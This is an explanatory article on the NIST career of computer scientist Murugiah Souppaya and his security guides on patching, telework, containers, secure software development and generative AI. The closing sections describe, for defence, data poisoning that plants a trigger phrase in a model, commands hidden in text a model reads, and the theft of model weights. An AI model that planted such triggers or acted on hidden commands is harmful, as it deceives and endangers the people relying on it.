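# Murugiah Souppaya: career and computer security guidance at NIST

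## Who is Murugiah Souppaya, and what posts has he held?

Murugiah Souppaya is a computer scientist who works on practical computer security, meaning how organisations configure, update and protect their computers and software. He is a Distinguished Technologist at HP Security Lab. Before that he spent more than two decades at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. There he co-wrote guides on subjects ranging from Windows 2000 settings to the development of generative AI models.

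The fullest account of his present job at HP is *Murugiah Souppaya*, a speaker biography from the International Cryptographic Module Conference (ICM Conference), a meeting about testing and certifying encryption products. According to the biography, he leads advanced development projects that help HP's customers adopt newer protections for endpoints, the laptops and other devices people use to reach a network. The projects are meant to further zero trust, a design that checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside the network. He also works with HP's researchers on long-term plans for security technology, and with its sales teams and leading customers on how to present and deploy it. Speaker biographies usually come from the speaker or the employer, so this one is better evidence of his post than of his achievements in it.

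The same biography lists his NIST job title as Computer Scientist. Federal News Network's *Murugiah Souppaya* (2016), a page for a radio interview about new guidance on telework, already listed the same title. Many older accounts like that one still describe him as working at NIST. Neither the biography nor the author notes on NIST's title pages include his education, the date he joined the agency or any awards.

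### NIST and the force of its guidelines

Most of Souppaya's guides list his affiliation as the Computer Security Division, part of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The laboratory does most of NIST's computer security work and develops tests, reference data and trial systems as well as written guidelines.

He also worked on projects of the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), where NIST and companies build example security systems and document them. One helps organisations prepare for quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) describe its two lines of work in *Mappings of Migration to PQC Project Capabilities to NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*. In one, participants demonstrate tools that search program code, networks and devices for encryption that a quantum computer could defeat. In the other,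 companies bring working versions of the replacement algorithms to a laboratory and test whether different companies' servers can communicate, and how fast. All of this work is done under controlled conditions, on systems that are not in operational use.

The two kinds of work lead to two series of publications. NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800 series gives guidelines on what an organisation should do about a given computer security problem, usually without specifying which product to buy. The SP 1800 series consists of practice guides that document example systems built at the NCCoE, including the commercial products in them. NIST attaches a notice that naming a product is not a recommendation.

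Whether a federal agency must follow an SP 800 guideline depends on what the Secretary of Commerce and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies, require. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision of NIST's high-level practices for building software securely, includes a recent version of the legal statement NIST prints near the front of its guidelines. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, NIST develops security standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements, for federal information systems. These do not apply to national security systems unless the officials who set policy for those systems expressly approve. The Secretary can make standards and guidelines binding on federal agencies, and an ordinary guideline cannot override the binding ones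 or alter the budget office's authority.

Use of the guide is voluntary for nongovernmental organisations, though a contract can require it, and the text has no US copyright. Booth and colleagues recommend that software buyers use the SSDF's terms when they state their security requirements to suppliers. A supplier that signs a contract with those requirements must then meet them.

NIST first releases many of these documents as initial public drafts, which are open for comment. Until NIST completes a new publication, existing requirements and procedures stay in force.

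### From Windows settings to post-quantum migration

The earliest NIST publication traced to Souppaya is *Systems Administration Guidance for Securing Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional System*, SP 800-43 (Souppaya, Harris and colleagues, November 2002). The guide was for people who set up and maintained office computers. It explained the security features of Windows 2000 and recommended settings for the operating system and popular applications. It included checklists and configuration templates, which let administrators apply the same settings to many machines. In NIST's catalogue entry, Souppaya is the only author from NIST, and the other three are from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. NIST withdrew the guide on August 1, 2018, because Windows 2000 was no longer supported.

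SP 800-43 shows that Souppaya was at NIST by late 2002 and was already senior enough to be named first on a guide. It may not have been his first publication, and he may have joined the agency well before it.

In October 2008, NIST replaced its 2005 configuration checklist, *Guidance for Securing Microsoft Windows XP Systems for IT Professionals* (SP 800-68), with a revision by Karen Scarfone, Souppaya and Paul M. Johnson. In the 2010s, Souppaya also co-wrote guides on patching, telework and containers, which are packaged applications that run in isolation while sharing their host's operating system kernel.

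By 2022 much of his published work concerned machines that an organisation uses but may never see. NIST's publications database lists two documents with his name on them dated April 20 of that year, one a practice guide to running a trusted cloud on VMware's software and the other about using policy to govern container platforms on trusted hardware. A third, in May, covered hardware-enabled security for cloud data centres and for edge computing, which processes data close to the user. All three address the same problem, which is that software cannot fully verify the machine it runs on, since an attacker who controls the machine can interfere with the software. Hardware-enabled security puts some of the checking into the chips. A guide from December 2022 covered how a buyer can confirm that a computer is genuine and was not tampered with during delivery.

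Souppaya kept working on desktop configuration as he took on other subjects. He was listed first on guidelines for managing mobile devices, published in May 2023, and in July 2023 he co-wrote guidance on the macOS Security Compliance Project, which gives administrators and auditors resources for securing and checking Apple computers. The macOS guidance has a similar purpose to the 2002 Windows guide.

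Two documents from 2025 show how broad his work had become. In February, NIST published the report of a workshop it had held a year earlier on threats to semiconductors over their life cycle. In June, it published a high-level guide to implementing a zero trust architecture, for organisations that keep data both on their own premises and with several cloud providers, and whose staff may connect from anywhere.

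His last major subject at NIST was replacing encryption algorithms. A capable quantum computer would threaten the public-key algorithms, which let two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret, and all of these need replacing. NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper Souppaya wrote with ten others, discusses how organisations can make such a change without interrupting the systems that depend on the old algorithms. It uses the term "crypto agility" for the capabilities this requires.

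Past replacements of cryptographic algorithms went slowly. Triple DES, a cipher introduced in 1999 as a stopgap, had a stronger successor by 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. SHA-1, a function that condenses a message into a short fingerprint used in digital signatures, has lasted even longer. Researchers found in 2005 that it was weaker than its designers intended, and the next year NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. NIST now recommends that everyone stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030. Older protocols had it built in, and systems that could not change had to keep communicating with systems that could.

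The size of post-quantum signatures is a further difficulty. A signature made with ML-DSA, one of the new algorithms, is 19,360 bits long. In their first draft, Barker and colleagues compared this with a 3,072-bit signature from RSA, the older algorithm, at roughly the same strength against ordinary computers. Networks and devices designed for the smaller signature have to carry one about six times as large.

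In January 2026 NIST's database listed 130 publications under Souppaya's name. The number is a fair measure of how long and steadily he published, but a poor measure of how much he wrote, because a workshop report counts the same as a full guide and the zero trust document of June 2025 lists him fifth among 95 authors. That June document was the newest entry, so the count omitted the final crypto agility paper, published in December 2025.

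### The move from NIST to HP

When an author leaves NIST before a document is published, NIST can mark the author's name on the title page and note that they did all their work on the document while at NIST. Five title pages from 2025 give conflicting evidence about Souppaya's departure.

| Date | Document | Authors marked as former NIST staff |
|---|---|---|
| March 5, 2025 | Crypto agility paper, first draft (Barker and colleagues) | Elaine Barker, Souppaya |
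| July 17, 2025 | Crypto agility paper, second draft (Barker and colleagues) | Elaine Barker, David Cooper |
| September 18, 2025 | Post-quantum mapping, draft (Newhouse and colleagues) | None |
| December 2025 | SSDF Version 1.2, draft (Booth and colleagues) | Souppaya, Donna Dodson |
| December 19, 2025 | Crypto agility paper, final (Barker and colleagues) | Elaine Barker, David Cooper, Souppaya |

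The December documents show that he had left by December 17, 2025, when NIST opened the SSDF draft for comment. If the mark in March was correct, he had already left by March 5. If it was a mistake, and the July and September title pages were up to date, he left between September 18 and December 17.

Some evidence supports the later dates. Cooper gained a mark between March and July, so somebody revised the marks in that period, and the removal of Souppaya's at the same time looks more like a correction than an oversight. The September page is weaker evidence than it seems, because its suggested citation gives the document's own number as 38 instead of 48, which raises doubt about whether anyone checked the authors' employment. Souppaya could also have left and come back for a time. A departure in the last months of 2025 seems somewhat more likely than one before March, but the title pages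 do not prove it.

NIST's website does not show when Souppaya left the agency. As of June 29, 2026, its page for the crypto agility paper by Barker and colleagues still had "(NIST)" after his name. It had the same label after the names of Elaine Barker and Cooper, who had also left. The label evidently records where the authors did the work, not where they work now.

The Computer Security Division lost many people in 2025. Citing two people familiar with the matter, the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that one round of departures included the division's chief, Matthew Scholl, group leaders Tim Hall and David Ferraiolo, and roughly ten other staff members. Nick Reese, a former policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the site that the loss of institutional knowledge would hurt NIST's security work. No known source links Souppaya's departure to this round or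 explains why he left.

There is no public date for his start at HP, though he was there by the spring of 2026. ICM Conference's *Conference Agenda 2026* (2026) lists him under HP Security Lab as the leader of an hour-long panel on April 23, on a subject he had worked on at NIST. ICM Conference's *From Algorithms to Agility*, the session description, says the panel took the crypto agility paper as its starting point and made the case for a common cryptographic interface. Applications would request encryption through a standard set of commands, so an organisation could change the underlying algorithm with little or no rewriting of the applications. Lily Chen, a NIST mathematician and co-author of the paper, was on the panel, along with the head of the bank Santander's quantum threat programme and people from three technology companies. Chen also had her own session on crypto agility just before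 the panel, with three other co-authors of the paper.

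## What do his guides on patching, telework and containers tell organisations to do?

Most of the advice in these guides is about preparation. Souppaya and his co-authors want an organisation to know what software it runs and to decide how it will respond to a flaw before anyone finds one. They developed this advice most fully for patching, which means changing installed software to correct a security flaw or other fault.

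### Two editions of the patching guide

NIST has published four versions of its patching guide, SP 800-40. Other people wrote the 2002 and 2005 versions, which covered procedures and how to set up a patching programme. Souppaya and Karen Scarfone of Scarfone Cybersecurity wrote the later two.

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Technologies*, Revision 3 (Souppaya and Scarfone, July 2013), concentrated on the tools that find and install patches. In the public draft, Souppaya and Scarfone (2012) described three ways a tool can learn which patches a computer is missing. A small program on each machine can report to a server, the server can scan machines over the network, or a monitor can watch network traffic for signs of outdated software. They advised organisations to introduce these tools on standard desktops and groups of similar servers first, and on old or unusual machines later. They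 also warned that attackers could alter patches or misuse the tool's credentials.

On April 6, 2022, NIST (2022) announced Revision 4, which replaced the 2013 edition. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) left most of the technology out of the new edition, *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, because they had concluded that organisations would gain more from rethinking their plans than from better tools. They wrote it mainly for chief information officers and others who manage risk. A companion practice guide, SP 1800-31, demonstrates the commercial tools.

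The 2012 draft said that many organisations had already made patching a routine part of running their computers, but the edition ten years later said that many could not keep up. By then there was more software to patch, on equipment that was more scattered and changed more often. Much of it was also directly exposed to the internet, whereas older systems had sat behind several layers of network defences.

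Their view of the main trade-off also changed. Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time, but it also leaves the organisation less time to test, and an untested patch can break something. In 2012 Souppaya and Scarfone warned that the breakage could do more harm than leaving the flaw in place. In 2022 they gave more weight to the danger of delay. They argued that an organisation can largely control when patching disrupts its work but cannot choose when an attack will, although managers tend to see an outage from patching as self-inflicted and one from an attack as somebody else's fault. They compared patching to servicing a fleet of company vehicles, a normal cost of staying in business. Their argument rests on reasoning, as they give no figures for how often patches break things or for what attacks cost.

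### How Revision 4 works

An organisation can respond to a flaw in four ways. It can accept the risk, perhaps because its defences already block the attack. It can mitigate the risk by patching, by switching off the vulnerable feature or by putting a firewall in front of the machine. It can transfer part of the risk by buying insurance or by moving to an online service whose supplier does the patching. It can avoid the risk by removing the software. An organisation that does nothing accepts the risk by default, including the risk from flaws it doesn't know about.

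Only a patch or an upgrade can remove a flaw completely while keeping all the software's functions. Organisations may still have ordinary reasons to wait. The vendor may not have finished the patch, or may have stopped supporting the product. Some regulated equipment needs long testing and certification first, and updating it early may void the warranty.

The planning starts with an inventory of computers and the software on them. Organisations once updated this inventory with a monthly or quarterly scan. Souppaya and Scarfone tell them to stop relying on such scans and recommend automated tools that keep looking for new machines and software, though they accept that the inventory will be close to complete at best. Besides software versions, staff need to record who administers each machine, what protects it, how much the organisation depends on it and when they may restart it.

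Souppaya and Scarfone consider it infeasible to assess each new flaw separately and work out the best response, so they advise organisations to make most of the decisions beforehand. The organisation sorts its machines into maintenance groups, which are sets of machines with similar needs. Laptops for travelling staff might form one group, since their users can tolerate some downtime. Servers in a data centre might form another, because staff can normally restart them only at scheduled times. Old industrial equipment that nobody can patch gets its own group as well. Souppaya and Scarfone object to listing such equipment as an "exception", because it still needs looking after.

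Each group then gets a plan for every situation that applies to it. Most patching is routine, and for this they suggest installing a patch on a few machines first and watching for trouble. In a large organisation, administrators and engineers might try it for a few days, then a wider group of volunteers for a few weeks. Everyone else gets some choice about when to install it until a deadline, when the organisation forces the installation or disconnects unpatched machines from the network. Routine patches are easy to put off, but delay makes emergencies worse because a new patch may not install until the older ones are in place.

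The emergency patching plan applies when a flaw is severe or attackers are already using it. The steps are much the same but faster. The trial on a few machines might last from a few minutes to a few hours, and the rest of the patching could follow within hours or days.

An organisation needs an emergency mitigation plan for when there is no patch yet or the patch is faulty, such as switching off the affected function or isolating the machine. Staff should have the means ready, since working out a method during an attack takes too long. Once a sound patch arrives, they install it and undo the temporary measure, with a deadline for each.

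Machines that cannot be patched need lasting protection, usually isolation that security engineers have reviewed in advance. A new flaw may require extra measures. The organisation should periodically ask whether each machine is still worth the cost of protecting it.

Staff also need a way to decide which plan applies and when to switch. One aid is the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency. When Revision 4 came out, a CISA directive required federal agencies to deal with each new entry within two weeks. Other organisations could use the catalogue voluntarily.

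After installing a patch, staff should check that it took effect and stays in place, since a user can uninstall it or a restored backup can bring back the old version. They can also reduce future patching by removing unneeded features and buying from suppliers who develop software carefully. The guide ends with questions for suppliers, including how many years they will keep fixing flaws and how often their patches cause customers serious problems.

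### Measuring whether patching works

Many organisations report only the percentage of machines or flaws they have patched. Souppaya and Scarfone consider this figure too simple to act on. If 10% of machines are unpatched, they could be the ones the organisation depends on most or the ones it sensibly left until last.

The patching guide proposes a table that groups flaws by importance along one side and machines by importance along the other. Each cell shows the percentage patched by the deadline and the average and median time to patch. In the guide's made-up data, staff patched critical flaws on the most important machines in 5.2 days on average and met the deadline 95.2% of the time. For minor flaws on unimportant machines, the figures were 80.4 days and 64.7%.

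The cells can also show patterns that an average hides. On the most important machines in the same data, staff fixed medium flaws faster than minor ones, in 12.9 days compared with 14.6, but they met the deadline for only 71.4% of the medium flaws, compared with 85.0% of the minor ones. Stricter deadlines for medium flaws would explain this, and a manager might then ask whether to change the deadlines or the staffing.

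An invented example shows how the plans and the measurements fit together. A firm has 390 laptops and 10 servers, all running the same file-sharing program. On a Monday morning, the vendor releases a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using. Nine of the servers hold customer records. The tenth runs an old warehouse system and a version of the program that the vendor no longer patches.

Staff look up the program in the inventory, find all 400 machines and turn to their emergency plans. They block outside access to the program on the servers, then patch ten laptops and one server and wait two hours. Nothing breaks, so they patch the other laptops that afternoon and the other eight customer servers that night, without waiting for the usual weekend maintenance. They move the warehouse server to a separate part of the network that only the warehouse terminals can reach. After confirming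 that the patch works, they remove the temporary block from the nine patched servers.

In practice some laptops will be switched off and some servers will be awkward to restart. Here are two ways the firm might stand on Tuesday morning:

| What staff did | Laptops patched | Servers patched | All machines patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched laptops and postponed the servers | 384 of 390 | 0 of 10 | 96% |
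| Worked on both groups at once | 351 of 390 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

A manager who saw only the last column would prefer the 96% row, although it leaves every server with customer records unpatched. The 39 unpatched laptops in the 90% row are a real problem, since an attacker may need only one of them to get in, but the firm has dealt with the machines whose loss would hurt it most. The 90% figure also doesn't reflect the isolation of the warehouse server.

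An overall average is misleading in the same way. If the laptops take one day each and the nine servers take twenty days each, the average across all 399 patched machines is only 1.4 days.

Any of these figures can be wrong if the data behind them are poor. Monthly scans miss flaws that appear and disappear between scans, and scans that do not log in to the machines usually miss some flaws too.

### The patching guide in 2026

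Revision 4 came out four years before AI made flaws much easier to find. According to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026), new models from Anthropic and OpenAI let researchers detect flaws, and in some cases quickly exploit them, on a scale that monthly patching was not designed to handle.

In February 2026, FIRST (2026), an association of security response teams, forecast a median of 59,427 published vulnerabilities for the year, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that the total had passed 100,000 by the middle of that month. This was more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

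Microsoft's monthly releases grew just as sharply. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 570 fixes in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. By then Microsoft had fixed 2,760 flaws in 2026, more than double its 2025 total, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes More Than 100 Critical Vulnerabilities in September Patch Tuesday* (2026). Krebs on Security reported in October that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month.

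These numbers support the advice to decide in advance, because nobody can study 974 flaws one at a time before the next batch arrives. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so staff install far fewer than 974 separate updates. Souppaya and Scarfone's 2012 draft noted that bundling lets an organisation test once and set priorities for the bundle as a whole. The large number of flaws therefore adds more work to assessing them than to installing the fixes.

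The September release also supports their advice to look beyond severity ratings. Qualys listed all but one of the flaws as critical (113) or important (860), but only two were known to be under attack. When nearly every flaw is in the top two classes, evidence of attacks and the importance of the affected machines are more useful than ratings for deciding what to patch first.

Although the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is steady, the number exploited can still rise as the total grows. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, or about 1%, as the trade news site CyberScoop reported. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, and no organisation runs all the affected software. Still, organisations may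 now need to use their emergency plans much more often than the few times a year they were written for.

Revision 4 is weakest on timing. If a trial takes a few days with one group and then a few weeks with another, Microsoft's next monthly release can arrive before the trial ends. The grace period for other users adds further delay. Such delays were tolerable when attackers needed time to turn a published flaw into a working attack, but AI may be shortening that time.

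No patching schedule is fast enough for some flaws. According to VulnCheck figures in BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026), 28.96% of known exploited vulnerabilities were attacked on or before the day they became public. In these cases, an organisation depends on its emergency mitigations and on having already limited what an attacker can reach. Souppaya and Scarfone offered their timings as examples, so an organisation can shorten them and still follow the guide, but it will do less testing and should expect more broken systems. That tradeoff seems sensible for machines exposed to the internet, but less clearly so for a hospital device or a factory controller.

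### Telework on hostile networks

Souppaya co-wrote both revisions of the telework guide, SP 800-46. Scarfone, Hoffman and Souppaya (2009) wrote Revision 1, *Guide to Enterprise Telework and Remote Access Security*. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) wrote the current edition, Revision 2, *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device (BYOD)*, published in July 2016. They had released a draft for comment that March, and Souppaya's radio interview with Federal News Network in April was probably about it.

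His telework guidance tells organisations to assume that someone will steal a laptop and try to read its files or use it to get into the network. They should therefore encrypt the storage or keep sensitive data off the device, and require strong proof of identity at login. They should also assume that attackers will listen to the connection or alter what passes over it. Encrypting the connection and having both ends prove their identity reduce this risk but don't remove it. Because some devices will pick up malicious software, organisations should check a device's condition before letting it onto the internal network.

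The guide covers four kinds of remote access, which differ mainly in where the programs run and where the data end up:

- A tunnel is an encrypted link, usually a virtual private network, from the worker's device to a gateway at the organisation. The programs and data stay on the device, where the tunnel does not protect them. Nor does it protect traffic between the gateway and the internal servers.
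- A portal is a server that runs the programs centrally and sends the worker web pages or images of a screen. Less data stays on the device, and the organisation has more control.
- With remote desktop access, the worker controls an office computer from elsewhere. Direct connections can hide their contents from the organisation's firewall, and every office computer reached this way needs nearly as much protection as a dedicated remote access server. Souppaya and Scarfone would allow it only in exceptional cases.
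- With direct application access, the worker connects to a single program, such as webmail, that handles its own encryption and login. They consider this acceptable in general only when the server sits at the edge of the network or in a public cloud.

An organisation can also match access to how much control it has over the device. Its own computers might reach many systems, employees' personal computers a few, and personal phones only webmail. When people bring their own devices into the office, the telework guide recommends a separate network that gives them no more access than they would have from home.

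In the telework guide, Souppaya and Scarfone advise placing the remote access server at the edge of the network in most cases, as a single point of entry. This advice has aged, and in the 2022 patching guide they wrote that this edge had largely ceased to exist. In the telework guide they already treat outside networks much as a zero trust design would, but they still assume that the internal network is protected. NIST continued to promote the guide in 2020 through a bulletin summarising its main points, *Security for Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device (BYOD)* (Scarfone, Greene and Souppaya, 2020).

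### Containers

NIST (2017) released the final *Application Container Security Guide*, SP 800-190, on September 25, 2017. Souppaya wrote it with Scarfone and John Morello of Twistlock, a company that sold container security software.

A container begins as an image, a package of the files an application needs. Developers store finished images in a registry. A tool called an orchestrator fetches the images, starts containers from them on host computers and monitors the running containers. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explained that staff normally do not change a container once it is running. To patch one, they build a new image, destroy the old container and start a replacement. Patching therefore moves largely from the people who run the computers to the developers who build the images.

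Each part of this arrangement has its own risks. An image may contain outdated components, malicious code or a password that a developer left inside. A registry can accumulate old images with known flaws, and someone may deploy one by mistake. An orchestrator may give too many people control over everything, or put a sensitive application on the same host as a poorly protected one. A flaw in the software that runs the containers can let an attacker break out of a container. An attacker who reaches the shared operating system kernel can threaten every container on the host.

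The recommended protections cover the same parts and add hardware, which can check that nobody had altered the software the host started with. For Linux hosts, Chandramouli and colleagues described controls that limit the requests a container can make to the operating system. For example, the host should refuse a container's request to restart it, because a container has no reason to do that.

Eight years after the guide came out, Souppaya and Morello discussed it on an EM360Tech podcast. Souppaya said they wanted people to "think of container security holistically" and to cover a container's whole life. The podcast page describes the guide's recommendations as still central to the field, but this is weak evidence because the page also promotes Morello's new company, which sells pared-down container images.

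### Mobile devices, servers and the status of the guides

The mobile device guide of May 2023 covers the phones and tablets that staff use to reach company networks and handle sensitive information. NIST's publications database lists five authors for it.

The telework guide refers readers to SP 800-123, a general guide to server security that Scarfone wrote with Wayne Jansen and Miles Tracy in 2008. Souppaya's own work on servers includes a 2011 guide to virtualization, which lets one computer run several separate operating systems, and a 2020 practice guide to managing the certificates that servers use to prove their identity.

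Of these patching, telework and container guides, only the 2013 patching guide and the 2009 telework guide appear to have been replaced. As of June 2025, the database listed no newer edition of the other guides under Souppaya's name, though it would not list a revision that NIST made without him.

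## What did he contribute to guidance on secure software and generative AI?

Souppaya co-wrote the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and its adaptation for AI models. The SSDF is meant to help developers release software with fewer flaws, while his patching guides are for organisations dealing with flaws in software they already run.

### From white paper to version 1.1

The first version of the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) was a white paper by Donna Dodson, Souppaya and Karen Scarfone. According to NIST's SSDF page, the draft came out on June 11, 2019, and the finished paper on April 23, 2020.

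A year later the SSDF became part of federal policy. On May 12, 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to consult industry, universities and other agencies and to find or write guidelines for securing the software supply chain (the suppliers, components and tools behind a finished program). NIST held a workshop that June and received more than 150 position papers. It released a draft of SSDF version 1.1 in September and the final text, SP 800-218, in February 2022.

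In *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022) added a practice on protecting the computers and networks where developers work, and several tasks, including one on recording where each component of a program came from. An appendix matches the clauses of Executive Order 14028 to the SSDF's practices, so that suppliers can explain how they are meeting the order's requirements.

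The three authors chose the practices from established documents, including some by industry groups, and introduced no new practices or terms. They arranged the practices so that buyers and suppliers could describe secure development in the same words. This was useful because few standard methods for organising software development cover security in any detail.

### How the SSDF works

Version 1.1 has 19 practices in four groups:

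- Prepare the Organization covers security requirements, staff roles, training, tools and the places where developers work.
- Protect the Software covers theft and tampering, and ways for customers to check that their copy is genuine.
- Produce Well-Secured Software, the largest group, covers design, coding, review, testing and default settings.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities covers finding flaws in released software, fixing them and tracing their causes.

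Each practice has one or more tasks, 42 in all, and each task comes with optional examples and references to the older documents. One practice, for instance, is to define security requirements, and one of its tasks is to tell outside suppliers about those requirements when the organisation will use their components in its software. The examples for that task include writing the requirements into contracts and having suppliers formally declare that they meet them.

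In the SSDF, Souppaya and colleagues prescribe outcomes and leave the choice of tools to the reader. A small firm that writes phone apps and a manufacturer of factory controllers can therefore use the same practices, in any programming language, without abandoning methods that already work. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a supplier has done a task well. Version 1.1 does not define terms such as "qualified person" and "well-secured", so each organisation has to define them itself. Two suppliers could both truthfully declare that they follow the SSDF while one does far more than the other. Souppaya and colleagues expected such differences and did not intend the SSDF as a checklist.

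The Secure Software Development Framework recommends "shifting left", which means addressing security early in development, because developers then generally need less effort to reach a given level of it. It counts unsafe settings, mistaken assumptions about what to trust and outdated risk analysis as vulnerabilities, as well as coding errors.

### Federal attestation rules

The differences between suppliers mattered more once federal agencies started asking them to sign attestations. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget, acting on Executive Order 14028, directed CISA to write a standard attestation form. CISA published the final form after two drafts, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*. The form was a self-attestation, in which a supplier signed a declaration that it followed practices derived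 from the SSDF.

Russell Vought, the budget office's director, ended the government-wide requirement on January 23, 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) holds each agency head ultimately responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network. Vought called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026) and complained that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and did not account for insecure hardware.

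Each agency can now set its own requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The Trump administration had already withdrawn a plan to add collection of the attestation forms to the government's general purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

Vought's criticism applies more to the attestation form than to the SSDF. A single declaration for every supplier fits poorly with practices that the authors wanted each organisation to adapt. They had still helped prepare for attestation, since they listed it among their examples and NIST published guidance on it alongside version 1.1. Now that the general requirement is gone, the SSDF matters to a federal supplier mainly when an individual agency asks for it.

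### The AI profile

In Executive Order 14110, his October 2023 order on AI, Biden directed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF covering generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, SP 800-218A, in 2024. Souppaya wrote it with Harold Booth, Apostol Vassilev and Michael Ogata of NIST, Martin Stanley of CISA, and Scarfone.

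NIST held a virtual workshop on January 17, 2024, to gather suggestions for the profile, and posted a recording on its website. Booth and colleagues released a draft on April 29 and took comments until June 2, and NIST published the final version on July 26. The profile is weak evidence of what Souppaya thinks about AI, because six people wrote it and it thanks the workshop's speakers without naming them.

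SP 800-218A is a community profile, a version of a NIST framework adapted to one field. It only adds to the practices in version 1.1 of the SSDF, so readers need both documents.

Secure software guidance needs additions for AI because the line between code and data is less clear than in ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and the training data may come from unknown sources. Users give a model instructions in plain language, so an attacker can hide a command in text that the model will read. Some models are also too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

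Booth and colleagues wrote the profile for organisations that develop their own models, those that build software around a model, and those that buy products containing AI. One purchase can involve all three, as when a hospital buys an appointment assistant from a software firm that relies on another company's model. The profile suggests that the hospital agree with the other two on who will do each task and how they will show it has been done.

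They added six tasks to the SSDF:

| New task | Priority | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Monitor development systems continuously for suspicious activity |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protect training and testing data from unauthorised access and changes |
| PS.1.3 | High | Protect model weights and configuration settings in the same way |
| PW.3.1 | High | Check data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using them |
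| PW.3.2 | Medium | Record where data came from, and which data have no known origin |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Include adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to mislead a model, in training and testing |

The profile also adds AI-specific advice to 32 of the SSDF's 42 existing tasks, marking each item as a recommendation, a weaker "consideration" or a note. Unlike the SSDF, it ranks tasks by priority, but 21 of the 48 are high priority and only five are low, so the ranking will not save a small firm much work.

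In the first version of the SSDF, task PW.3.1 was about telling suppliers what security they must provide. Souppaya and colleagues moved that task and retired its number in version 1.1. The AI profile reuses the number for checking training data, which could confuse people who know the first version.

### Protecting model weights

Task PS.1.3 is to protect "all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorized access and modification". Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's controls, and altering the weights can change what the model does without any change to ordinary code.

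For this task, Booth and colleagues recommend that developers keep the weights apart from the training data, watch continuously for leaks and changes, and give people and programs only the access they need. Developers should also add protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person or computers with no network connection. Under a related task, Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to weights and suggest that developers consider preventing all human access. Developers who publish a model's weights need not keep them secret but should still watch for changes.

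Suppose an insurance company trains a model to help settle small claims. An engineer stores the finished weights in a repository separate from the customer records used in training. Only the program that loads the model can read the weights. Researchers send test claims through an internal service, so they never handle a copy of the weights.

The engineer also computes and signs a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The loading program checks the fingerprint at every start and stops if it doesn't match. Two managers must approve any export of the weights, and security staff get an alert if someone copies an unusual amount of data from the repository.

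The profile does not prescribe these steps, so another company could carry out the task with different ones, but it would have to decide for itself how much protection is enough. Booth and colleagues wrote that NIST was considering adding implementation examples to a later version, which would help smaller developers most.

The hash in this example shows only that nobody has changed the weights since the engineer signed them. If an attacker corrupted the training data beforehand, the corrupted model will still pass the check.

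### Checking training data

Practice PW.3 covers that earlier stage. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that cause a model to learn something harmful. A few hundred false records might train the insurance model to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase.

Under PW.3.1, Booth and colleagues recommend checking that nobody has tampered with the data and, where possible, verifying where it came from. Developers should then choose suitable methods for analysing and cleaning the data, such as detecting anomalies, filtering, fact-checking and reducing noise. Booth and colleagues list having a person examine the data only as something to consider.

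Human review cannot be the main defence for a large dataset. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 200 of one million documents, and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is 1 − 0.9998^1,000, or about 18%, and the reviewer might not recognise it. Software can check every document, but it may miss poisoned ones that look ordinary.

Booth and colleagues accept that developers will not always know the provenance of their data, the record of where it came from, and ask them to list the data whose origin is unknown. They also suggest storing the training data securely, because consulting it later can help find the cause of a flaw. If the insurance model started approving suspicious claims, staff could search the stored records for the phrase and see which source had supplied the ones containing it.

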